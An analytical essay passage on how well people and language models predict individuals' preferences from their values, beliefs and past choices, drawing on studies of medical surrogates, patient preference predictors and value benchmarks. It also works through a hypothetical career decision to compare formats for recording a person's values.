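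Beliefs may matter as much as values. In a 2009 experiment by Volandes, all eight surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly guessed what care the patient they represented would choose, compared with two of the six who had only heard a description. Perhaps the video gave them a more accurate picture of what their patient was accepting or refusing. But the experiment had only 14 pairs and three kinds of care to choose from, so its evidence is only suggestive.

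A surrogate can also know the ends and the facts and still choose wrongly. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates thought they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may have come from the partners' different feelings about risk. Suppose a husband knows that his wife wants to live and dreads being in a coma. If an operation has an 80% chance of saving her and a 20% chance of leaving her in one, he may accept odds that she would refuse. Knowing more about her past may not correct such errors. A study that gave people a patient's life story concluded, in the words of its title, that *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*.

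### Software that predicts for one patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would compare a patient with survey respondents of similar age, sex and background. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* accepts that such a program might well predict a patient's choices more accurately than most relatives would. But critics objected that statistics about similar people ignore the patient's own reasons, so the paper proposes a personalized version, P4. Its developers would train a language model further on material by or about the patient, then ask it what the patient would choose.

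*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposal's developers have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. It cites a similar program, which Starke and colleagues built with somewhat different methods. That program reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, about the same as human surrogates. As with the surrogates, we would need to know how often the majority answer was right to tell whether the program detects anything specific to individuals.

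Earp and colleagues also cite a language model that used interviews to predict people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, which they describe as close to how reliably people repeat their own answers after two weeks. Researchers often calculate such figures by dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model predicts 68% correctly, its adjusted score is 85%. This adjustment is reasonable, since nobody can predict an answer more reliably than the person gives it, but the adjusted score can't be compared directly with a surrogate's 68%.

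*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes the more basic objection that a model able to produce text resembling a patient's writing won't necessarily predict her medical choices correctly. The paper accepts that a P4 should work when the patient's records contain relevant statements, for example about a treatment, her tolerance of risk or her religion.

For the value generalization problem, it matters whether the model finds a patient's preference already stated or infers it from her values and beliefs. A model that finds an old email in which she refuses a feeding tube has looked up her answer. It makes the kind of prediction de Font-Reaulx has in mind when it infers that she would refuse one from her wish to be independent and her belief that she would never eat unaided again. A single accuracy figure for a P4 would combine the two.

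### Values, past choices and demographics

Outside medicine, *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compared value profiles, which are short written descriptions of a person's values, with other ways of predicting the person's ratings. Researchers condensed examples of a person's ratings into a profile, and a model then estimated the person's ratings from it. The examples held the most predictive information, and the profiles kept more than 70% of it. Demographics held the least. Grouping people by profile also explained the differences in their ratings better than the most predictive demographic grouping did.

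The advantage of value profiles over demographics is encouraging for predicting preferences from values. But the profiles were almost certain to predict less well than past choices, because a summary of someone's ratings can't hold more information about that person than the ratings themselves. A profile could still help if the next question is very unlike the earlier ones. Ruth's ratings of twenty newspaper articles might predict her rating of the next article very well but be hard to apply to a ban on visits to the care home, whereas a sentence about her devotion to her father would apply directly. A fair test of the layered account would therefore need questions for which past choices are a poor guide.

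*ExpertIVS* (2026) shows how much the choice of questions affects the result. Language models were given written accounts of individuals' values and retook the World Values Survey, a long international questionnaire, as those individuals. Average accuracy across 12 countries was 90.78% with demographic details and 90.54% without them. These scores are far higher than relatives', but the accounts already contained direct evidence about the answers. For example, predicting that religion is important to a man takes little generalization when his account includes weekly church attendance.

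The same researchers asked the models to infer people's demographic details from the descriptions of their values. Accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the United Kingdom. People's values evidently reveal only a limited amount about their demographic groups, which helps explain why demographics are a poor substitute for values when predicting individual opinions.

Value questionnaires offer a more standardized profile. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses 959 Americans' answers to a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's 19 values. The researchers averaged each person's answers for each value and adjusted them for that person's overall average, so a high score means that the person cares about the value more than about the others. They then chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. This selection covers unusual people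 well, but a model may find them easier to tell apart than two ordinary people.

A profile of this kind also leaves out beliefs. Suppose Ruth and another daughter, Nadia, have identical scores on all 19 values. Ruth thinks visitors bring most of the flu into the home, and Nadia thinks the staff do. Anyone predicting from the scores alone has to make the same prediction for both, and will be wrong about one of them if Ruth favours the ban and Nadia opposes it.

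### Inside the Deep Value Benchmark

Predicting preferences from a person's values requires identifying those values first. The Deep Value Benchmark concerns this step. In it, language models followed the user's value in only 30% of their predictions. Ashkinaze and colleagues used moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and making amends, and five of Schwartz's values, including tradition and security. They paired these values with superficial features, such as formal or informal address. People had rated the features as shallow and the two versions of each as about equally attractive.

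In one example, a user chooses between two tools for reviewing contracts. One adapts to its users and tries to limit harm to the people involved, while the other always works the same way and corrects past errors. Given that the user repeatedly chose the first tool, a model has to predict whether the user would prefer a tool that limits harm but doesn't adapt, or one that adapts and corrects errors. The researchers put up to 12,000 such questions to each of nine models and obtained 104,725 usable answers. The share of answers that followed the value ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

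Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. They followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. Bayes' rule explains why this is reasonable:

odds after the examples = odds before × P(choices | user follows the value) / P(choices | user follows the style)

The value and the style make the examples equally probable, so no number of examples changes the odds between them. The benchmark therefore measures a model's assumptions about people before it receives the choices.

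A single example that separated value from style could reverse the prediction. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a user follows the value rather than the style, and then sees the user choose the value when the two conflict. If value-followers do this 90% of the time and style-followers 10%, the chance rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their perfect pairing of value and style is a deliberate worst case, and real choices usually include some that separate the two.

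They also tried different instructions on a smaller set of 1,302 questions. When the models had to reason step by step, they followed the value only 25% of the time and often mentioned the superficial features in their written reasoning. When told to go by the user's underlying values, they followed the value 33% of the time. This result is harder to excuse than the original 30%, because the instructions had made clear that values should decide, not style.

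People did much better on a related but easier task. The researchers told them which value the user preferred, and they picked the matching option in 91% of 200 trials. The options also kept their original pairings, so no habit of choosing by style favored the wrong option. Language models scored 95% on the same task. Inferring the value from the choices seems to be the hard part, since both people and models can apply a value once they are told it.

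Even the high scores don't show that models can reason from ends to means. An option written to represent harm avoidance mentions avoiding harm, so a reader can often match it to the value by its wording. Predicting Ruth's view of the ban on visits takes more than matching words, because a description of the ban might not mention her father.

The benchmark's "deep" values may not be terminal values either. Someone may, on reflection, endorse tradition only because they think it holds families together. A model that scored 100% on the benchmark could still wrongly predict that this person would keep a tradition that was dividing their family.

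The 30% figure may no longer describe the best systems, because the newest of the nine models came out in April 2025 and developers have since released far more capable ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest tracking how scores change between generations of models. This would be more informative than any single score, since people can't be expected to follow their deep values every time.

### Whether models treat hard work as a means

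*Utility Engineering* comes closer to testing the link between means and ends, though it examines language models' own preferences rather than people's. It found that more capable models valued starting states more consistently with how they valued the outcomes those states led to. Capability was measured by scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

They also repeated the test with unrealistic probabilities. In one scenario, working hard made a promotion less likely. Suppose a model values a promotion at 10 and no promotion at 0. If hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time and taking it easy does so 20% of the time, the model should value working hard at 7 and taking it easy at 2. Reversing the probabilities should reverse those values. The models' preferences fitted the realistic version much better, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the good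 fit.

This is consistent with models valuing hard work for what it leads to. But they may instead have picked up from human writing that hard work and promotions are both good, and that the more useful of two actions usually gets more praise. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to convince a model that hard work no longer led to promotion and see whether it stopped preferring hard work, much as psychologists devalue a rat's food. Even then, a model could pass the test and have perfectly layered preferences of its own, yet know too little about Ruth to work out hers.

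### An experiment that would isolate the links

None of these studies isolates how much prediction improves when an observer knows which things a person wants as a means to which others. The Wikipedia game study measured the gain from modelling players' routines. Ditto's trial gave surrogates the patient's values but didn't vary the links between values and treatments.

In a more direct experiment, researchers would first ask several hundred people what their ends are, how they would trade those ends off, and what they think leads to what. The researchers would then give a language model different parts of this information and ask it to predict each person's preferences between new outcomes. Using the same model throughout would keep its general knowledge constant.

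| Version | What the model receives about the person |
|---|---|
| Majority | Nothing, so it gives the most common answer |
| Demographics | Age, sex, education and similar facts |
| Past choices | A set of earlier choices that took as long to collect as the interview |
| Ends only | The person's ends and their weights |
| Ends and own links | The same ends, plus the person's beliefs about what leads to what |
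| Ends and borrowed links | The same ends, plus another participant's beliefs |

The key comparison would be between predictions from a person's ends alone and predictions from the same ends plus the person's own links. The borrowed links are a control, because a longer description might help for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. If they helped as much as the person's own links, the personal beliefs would have contributed nothing. The model would use common sense about causes even when given only the ends, so the comparison would measure the value of knowing this person's beliefs, rather than the value of means-end reasoning in general.

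Someone who hasn't seen the predictions should write the new outcomes, which should differ from anything in the interviews or past choices. The outcomes most worth asking about are those where predictions made with the person's links differ from predictions made without them. Suppose 300 people each answer 40 questions, and the two sets of predictions differ on 1,200 of the 12,000 answers. If the predictions with links are right on 720 of these and the others on 480, the links have added 240 correct predictions, or two percentage points across all the answers. This gain may look small because the links could make a difference on only those 1,200 answers.

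The participants should also answer the same questions again two weeks later. Suppose they repeat 82% of their answers. If accuracy rises from 70% with ends alone to 74% with the links, the links have closed a third of the gap between 70% and 82%.

In a final stage, the researchers could change a belief by asking a random half of the participants to suppose that visitors bring almost no flu into care homes. They would then ask everyone about the ban on visits. The layered account predicts that people like Ruth, who favour the ban because they think it would protect a parent, will turn against it, while people who favour it because they dislike the Sunday crowds should keep their opinion. The researchers would have to write down in advance who was expected to change, and give every version of the model the same information. If the version with each person's own links identified the people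 who changed their minds, and the version with only their past choices didn't, that would be strong evidence for de Font-Reaulx's proposal. If past choices did just as well, an observer would have little reason to spend an hour asking Ruth why she wants things.

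## What a record of a person's values must contain

An assistant that predicts what people want has to keep a record of what it learns about them. If the record has no place for a fact that matters, the predictions will be wrong however well the assistant interviewed them. Suppose Elena, an engineer, lives ten minutes from her elderly mother and visits her four times a week. A firm in a city four hours away has offered her a better-paid job. An observer wants to predict whether she will take it, and what she would want in situations nobody has mentioned yet.

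### Predictions that go wrong

The record has to keep terminal worth separate from total value, as the V(o) formula does. Elena wants the extra salary from the job only to buy a house, which is worth 30 to her. The job would raise her chance of buying one from 20% to 70%, so the salary is worth 15. If the observer records only these totals and an aunt then leaves Elena a house, the observer will still expect the salary to tempt her, even though it is now worth nothing to her.

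The record must base the strength of each causal link on Elena's own beliefs. A serious fall with nobody nearby to help her mother would be worth −60 to Elena. She puts the yearly risk at 5% if she stays and 20% if she moves, so the added risk lowers the value of moving by 9. Her mother's doctor might put the second figure at 6%, which would lower it by only 0.6. An observer who used the doctor's figure would greatly underestimate how reluctant Elena is to leave.

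Some links aren't causal. Elena likes making music, and in the evenings she plays the piano. Playing a sonata is a way of making music, not a cause of it. The philosophers Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, call a want like this a *realizer desire*, because playing the sonata would realize something Elena wants for its own sake. If the observer lists "makes music" and "plays a sonata" as separate ends worth 6 each, an evening at the piano scores 12. The observer will then expect her to turn down a concert ticket she values at 8, but she will take it, because the evening at the piano is worth only 6 to her.

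Drawing the sonata as a cause of music-making would avoid the double counting, but it would misdescribe the relation, because a cause can fail to produce its effect and Elena can't play the sonata without making music. The record therefore needs one kind of link for "leads to" and another for "counts as", and a preference ranking can't express either. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives everyday examples of both: people may look after their health to be there for their children, and value family as part of a flourishing life.

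One means can also serve several ends. Living nearby protects Elena's mother and lets Elena have ordinary suppers with her. If the record includes only the protection, the observer will expect Elena to move away once her mother has a full-time carer, even though she may well stay for the suppers.

The observer also needs to know how the worth of something changes with its amount. Elena's four weekly visits are worth 20 to her in total. If she is offered something worth 10 to cut back to one visit a week, an observer whose record lists each visit as worth 5 will predict that she would refuse, because she would lose 15. But if the first visit of the week is worth 12 and the other three are worth 8 together, she would lose only 8 and would accept.

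Trade-offs change with circumstances too. Elena usually takes the slow bus to save money, but on the night her mother falls she takes a taxi without looking at the fare. An observer who gave money a single average weight could get both choices wrong. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that hunger and scarcity also change how patient people are. Some wants depend on a condition. Elena sings in a choir and wants to continue only as long as she enjoys it. If the choir closed after she had lost interest, an observer who had recorded singing as an unconditional end would wrongly expect her to be disappointed.

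Every entry needs a measure of how sure the observer is, because different values can lead to nearly the same behaviour. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who chose routes by weighing fuel use, comfort and travel time. One driver gave fuel a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and time 0.67, but the algorithm estimated weights of about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 from the driver's behaviour. The two sets of weights produced nearly the same routes because faster roads also tended to use less fuel.

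The error would matter if fuel use and travel time stopped rising and falling together. Suppose a new route saves one unit of fuel, takes 0.2 units longer and is equally comfortable. With the estimated weights it scores 0.15 − 0.09 = +0.06, so the observer predicts that the driver will take it. With the true weights it scores −0.13, so the driver won't. A record of all the weights that fitted the driver's behaviour would have shown that the driver might make either choice. It would have to store the weights in combinations, because a higher weight for fuel was plausible only with a lower one for time.

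Elena also has lunch with her mother every Sunday, which began as a way of checking on her. People can keep valuing a means after its original purpose is gone, so the record should mark the lunches as something she may now want for their own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that an intrinsic desire affects feelings, attention and learning as well as action, so the evidence need not come from her choices. If Elena looks forward to Sunday and collects recipes for it even in weeks when she already knows her mother is well, she probably wants the lunches for more than checking on her mother.

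Finally, the observer needs a rule for revising the record. Suppose Elena stops going to the choir. She may have heard that the new conductor is bad, or she may have lost interest in singing. Or she may only ever have gone to see a friend who has now left. In the first case a belief of hers has changed, in the second an end has changed, and in the third the observer was wrong about why she went. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether she would join another choir. Bayes' rule can divide the probability among them only if the record allows for all three.

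Entries should also become less certain as they age. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people give more priority to emotionally meaningful relationships as they grow older. An observer who interviewed Elena at 30 shouldn't rely on the same weights when she is 60.

### What each format has room for

Unlike a utility function, a reward function combined with a world model records both what things are worth in themselves and what leads to what. The causal Bayesian network that de Font-Reaulx proposes does the same once the observer assigns a worth to each end. The probabilities in his network describe the person's uncertainty about the world, so a second layer of probabilities is needed to describe the observer's uncertainty about the person.

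The decision analyst Ralph Keeney uses two diagrams. The first, a hierarchy of fundamental objectives, breaks each objective into its parts, so Elena's "my mother has a good life" might divide into safety, company and independence. The second, a network, shows which means would help to achieve these objectives. Together they separate what an objective consists of from what leads to it, a distinction that a causal network doesn't make. But the arrows have no strengths, so an analyst has to add probabilities and weights before calculating anything.

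Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a person's *value system* in two parts. The first is a *grounding function*, which scores every option on every value, for example how sustainable a route is. They assume that everyone in a society shares this function. The second is the person's own set of weights, which combine the scores into a total. In their example, a short route through a congested centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the short route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to them.

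The grounding function is a list of "counts as" links, and the weights are easy to read. In tests on random pairs of action sequences, the learned value systems matched the preferences of simulated drivers at least 95% of the time and those of simulated firefighters more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had programmed these agents to choose by a weighted sum, so the tests show only that the algorithm can recover a weighted sum when agents use one. The researchers acknowledge that their flat list of values leaves out hierarchy and context, and suggest adding both.

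In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) deliberately leave out means, following the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion counts as a value. A chatbot interviews people about such choices and produces *value cards*, each listing what a person pays attention to when choosing. One person's card for honesty may be about matching claims to the evidence, while another's may be about choosing words that the listener won't misunderstand.

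The researchers then link the cards in a *moral graph*. A link means that most participants who judged it thought one value wiser than another in a certain context. One value is wiser than another if somebody who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other in that context. The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans, who discussed how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links.

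These links could help an observer guess how someone's values might change, which few other formats are designed to do. But they record which changes a group thought wise, and a particular person may never make them. Participants judged each link after reading a story, written by a language model, about someone who had made that change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might have swayed the participants.

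The evidence that the cards apply to new situations is also limited. Participants endorsed cards written for their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for other scenarios 38.3% of the time. But the software chose which cards to show partly by their similarity to the participant's own values, and the study used only three scenarios. Participants were also judging which values would be wise to apply, so the result doesn't show that anyone could predict their choices from the cards.

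Plain text is the easiest format to produce, but Edelman and colleagues object that it has no structure to guide a language model's reasoning. A model told to "be helpful to users" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They also point out that when a model drafts a description of a user's values during a long conversation, some of the "values" may be suggestions that the user merely accepted.

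The exam example shows a problem with vague principles more than with text itself. "Elena wants a higher salary only to buy a house" is plain text, and it states the link that a utility function leaves out. A detailed enough description could include everything in the table below, but the format doesn't require the writer to include it or ensure that a language model uses it the same way each time. Edelman and colleagues instead want more structured "thick" models of value, which they describe as still mostly theoretical.

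In the table, "yes" means that the format has a place for the information, whether or not anybody has filled it in.

| Requirement | Utility function | Reward function and world model | Causal network with worths | Keeney's diagrams | Learned value system | Value cards and moral graph | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal worth apart from total value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | If written |
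| The person's own causal beliefs | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | If written |
| "Counts as" links | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If written |
| Means that serve several ends | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | If written |
| Trade-offs that change with amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | If written |
| Context | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | If written |
| The observer's uncertainty | No | No | No | No | No | No | If written |
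| A mark for means now wanted for themselves | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | If written |
| A rule for revision | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | If written |

A causal network only partly meets the requirement for revision because it has a rule for updating beliefs about facts but none for changing ends. Combining it with Keeney's hierarchy would cover most of the requirements, but the observer would still have to add a probability to each entry and decide when to replace an old entry.

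### A better-paid job or a parent nearby

Encoding Elena's choice in three of these formats shows how much the gaps matter. In a causal network, the observer records her ends, how much each is worth to her, and how she thinks each option would affect them. If she moves, she will see her mother once a month, which is worth 4. Both jobs offer the company of colleagues, which is worth 10. Her expected totals are 33 if she stays and 23 if she moves, so she turns the job down.

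The firm now offers to let her work from home permanently at the higher salary. She has never considered this, but the observer can infer most of its effects from entries already in the record.

| What Elena values | She stays in her job | She moves | She works remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with her mother | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Her mother's safety | −3 | −12 | −3 |
| Owning a house | 6 | 21 | 21 |
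| Colleagues' company | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 23 | 38 |

The observer predicts that she will accept. The prediction depends heavily on how much she values her colleagues' company, since she would keep her present job if that were worth more than 15. Her earlier refusal doesn't show how much she values it, because both of her options then offered it equally. The prediction also depends on her beliefs. If she thinks firms dismiss remote workers first, and that her chance of buying a house would therefore be only 40%, remote work is worth 29 and she will stay in her present job.

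Suppose a learned value system's grounding function scores options from 0 to 1 on closeness to family and on financial security. Elena's present job scores 1 and 0.3, and the job in the city scores 0.2 and 1. If her two weights add up to 1, her refusal of the city job shows only that closeness has a weight above about 0.47. Remote work scores 1 on both values, so the observer can predict that she will prefer it without knowing the weights more precisely. But the scores are the same for everybody, so her private fear of dismissal can't affect the prediction. The company of her colleagues isn't on the list of values, and if the observer added it, they would need to ask her for its weight.

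A value card for Elena might be called "Being there". It could list ordinary evenings, signs that her mother is worried, and chances to help before her mother has to ask. The card suggests that remote work would appeal to her. Unlike the table of numbers, it also suggests that ten hours of video calls a day would spoil much of the benefit, even with her mother ten minutes away. But it contains nothing about her salary or her colleagues, so the observer would have to ask her whether the appeal is strong enough.

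A utility function that covers only the original two options would contain just the numbers 33 and 23, so the observer would have to ask Elena about a third option. Keeney's diagrams would show what remote work affects, but they couldn't settle the choice alone, because remote work improves some things and worsens another. A language model could probably predict her choice from a good written description of her, as long as the description included how she feels about working alone.

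None of these records yet shows whether Elena wants to live near her mother for her mother's sake or her own. Barrett points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Suppose Elena's brother moves in with their mother. If Elena visits mainly so that her mother has company, the visits will matter less and the city may become more attractive. If she visits because she enjoys it, her brother's arrival changes little. The observer could note her reason beside the 20 points for time with her mother, or divide the points between the two ends.

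### What the record costs

Twenty outcomes form 190 pairs that an arrow might connect, and a hundred form 4,950. The number of probabilities can grow even faster, because a full table needs one for every combination of an outcome's causes. If each cause acts independently of the others, the observer needs only about one number per cause.

A record can leave out most possible links because they would not change any prediction. A link's effect is the worth of the end multiplied by the change in the end's probability. Suppose remote work makes Elena one percentage point more likely to forget a choir practice, which would be worth −2 to her. The link contributes −0.02, which is too small to reverse her preference for remote work, since that has a margin of 5. An observer should be more careful with very bad outcomes, since a 0.1% chance of something worth −10,000 contributes −10. Small effects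 can also add up if hundreds of them favor the same option.

The observer needs to store only Elena's ends and her unusual beliefs, and can work out the ordinary links in the network when a new outcome comes up. For example, the observer can infer, without asking her, whether working from home would save her the journey to the office.

Storing values for groups instead of individuals also saves effort. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a society by one shared meaning for each value, a set of value systems, and an assignment of each person to one of those systems. If a thousand people each had their own weights for five values, the record would need 5,000 weights. Sorting them into four groups would reduce this to 20 weights and a thousand group labels.

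The drawback of grouping people is that everybody in a group gets the same prediction. The groups may also reflect something other than values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which used travellers' stated preferences, the groups partly reflected why people were travelling, such as for shopping or business. Software that grouped Elena with the business travellers on a Tuesday could mispredict what she wants on Saturday. The paper leaves separating people's goals from their values to future work.

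Whether to ask Elena about an outcome depends on how likely the observer is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that she wants the remote job, a wrong guess would do her 10 units of harm, and answering a question would do her 1 unit of harm in time and annoyance. Guessing has an expected harm of 2. If her answer is certain to be right, asking has a harm of only 1, so the assistant should ask. But people can misjudge what they want. If her answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking has an expected harm of 2, the same as guessing: 1 from the question and 1 from the possible mistake. If the assistant is already 95% sure, guessing has an expected harm of 0.5, which is less than the harm of asking even if her answer is certain to be right.

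Building the record takes time too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons of simulated action sequences to learn what two values meant for firefighters. A person who spent ten seconds on each comparison would need about 28 hours, although a society that shared these meanings would have to learn them only once. The interviews for the moral graph took a median of 15 minutes. If an interview of that length saved Elena from answering 30-second questions later, it would have to replace 30 of them to make up the time, so for a single decision a direct question is much faster.

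The choice of question also matters. Edelman and colleagues note that an interviewer could ask about endlessly many comparisons, so choosing useful ones already requires some idea of what values are like. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, the interviewer has to think to ask about cases where the truth would be unkind. Elena's record makes the choice easier because it shows that the prediction about remote work depends on her colleagues and her fear of dismissal.

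Asking how much she would miss her colleagues would also help to predict what she thinks of a shared office near her home, or of early retirement. A direct question about whether she wants the remote job settles only that decision, but it can reveal an end the observer never thought of, such as not wanting her bedroom to become her workplace. The assistant should therefore ask about the job itself when a mistake would be serious. If her answer contradicts the prediction, the assistant can ask why and correct the record.
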